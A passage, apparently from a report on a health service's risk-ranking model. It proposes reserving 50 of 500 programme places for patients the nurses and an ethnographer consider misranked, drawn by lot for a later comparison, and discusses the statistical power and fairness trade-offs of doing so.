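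The list can also leave room for disagreement. The service could fill 450 places with the model and reserve 50 for people whom the ethnographer and the nurses consider badly ranked. If they nominated 100 people and drew the 50 by lot, the service could compare the two halves a year later. A comparison this small would reveal only a large benefit. If 40% of such patients go into hospital without the programme and 10% with it, the difference would almost certainly be visible, but a fall from 40% to 30% would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. Reserving the places also means that 50 people whom the model would have chosen go without the programme. Whoever sets the number should explain it to the team and be willing to change it once the results are in.
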